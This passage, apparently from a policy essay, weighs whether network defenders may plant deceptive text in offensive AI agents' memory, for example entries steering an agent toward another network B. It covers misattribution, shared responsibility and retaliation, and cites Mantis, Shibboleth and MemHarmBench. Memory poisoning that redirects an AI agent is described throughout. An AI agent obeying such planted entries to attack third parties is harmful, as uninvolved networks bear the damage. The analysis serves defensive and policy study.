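Suppose the planted entry makes B look like an easy target, and the agent attacks it. B's logs show the agent's requests and their source address, which may belong to a hijacked machine. The logs contain nothing from A. B's investigators may reasonably conclude that the operator chose B, and look for a motive the operator never had.

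Identifying the agent's software would not correct the mistake. Shibboleth can infer the model and harness but not who is behind the attack, and its result should be the same whether the agent chose B itself or followed a planted entry. B normally has no access to the evidence that would explain the choice, which is in the operator's memory store and in A's records of what its decoy sent.

The operator is still responsible for sending an agent to break into networks, whatever the agent read at A. But A's defender may share responsibility for the attack on B, and B has no reason to suspect that another defender was involved. An operator who is caught could also falsely claim that somebody had planted the instruction. A could help settle such a dispute by keeping a dated copy of every planted text and putting a unique marker in each, though these records would also preserve evidence against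 A. Investigators who recovered the agent's memory could then match the entry to its source, unless the agent had dropped the marker when summarizing the text.

Blaming the wrong party is more serious when states are involved. If B's government mistakenly blames the operator's state and takes countermeasures, it may itself be acting unlawfully, in the view of the *Tallinn Manual* experts.

### The case for active deception

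Supporters point to the imbalance between attacker and victim. An offensive agent can move easily from one network to the next, while victims, as Stener notes, must rely on overburdened and under-resourced law enforcement. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* describes a hospital's security chief who watches a theft in progress and may only document it and call the FBI. This overstates the restriction, since the hospital can cut the connection on its own network, though it would break the law by accessing the next computer to interrupt the transfer.

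Such a victim can respond by planting text, which takes little work and requires no action outside its own network. If the victim places the text well, it affects only agents that have gone where they weren't permitted. Even text that rarely works may deter operators if the risk of false entries leads them to review or erase their agents' memories. That deterrence would also benefit networks that planted nothing.

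Deterrence and secrecy conflict, though. False entries can deter operators only if they know that defenders plant them, but that knowledge also helps operators prepare. In the Shibboleth paper, Pasquini and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset" because each technique becomes less effective as it becomes public.

### The case against

Opponents argue that defenders should not release something they cannot observe, limit or withdraw. A defender cannot tell whether the agent saved the entry or whom it will affect, and the MemHarmBench results suggest that labeling the entry as being about network A would not reliably confine its effects to that network.

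The defender also gets the benefit while strangers bear much of the risk. B has not consented to that risk and cannot protect itself against it specifically. The usual justification for deception, that it hurts only intruders, does not apply to B. Attackers may also retaliate. Raghavan and colleagues report that when the FBI disrupted the Flax Typhoon hacking operation, the China-based attackers flooded the bureau and its partners with traffic. They stopped only when they realized they were attacking the FBI, a protection that a private company would not have.

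Mantis's developers acknowledge some of these limits. They write that legal and ethical concerns restrict where defenders can use hack-back, and they offer the tarpit as a more general alternative. They ran their attacking agents in virtual machines with no internet access beyond essential secure channels, which was a sensible precaution but meant the experiments could not reveal harm to outsiders.

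Shibboleth's developers, two of whom had worked on Mantis, chose to identify agents without taking over their machines. They say methods like Mantis's counterattack and BlackSea are not generally applicable because they can count as hack-back.

The objection about third parties is strongest against entries that tell an agent what to attack or teach it general lessons about common products. It is much weaker against a fake password for A's own service or a false report that A's servers are decoys, because neither gives the agent much reason to behave differently at B. These are also among the planted entries most likely to work, so a defender loses relatively little by ruling out the more dangerous kinds.
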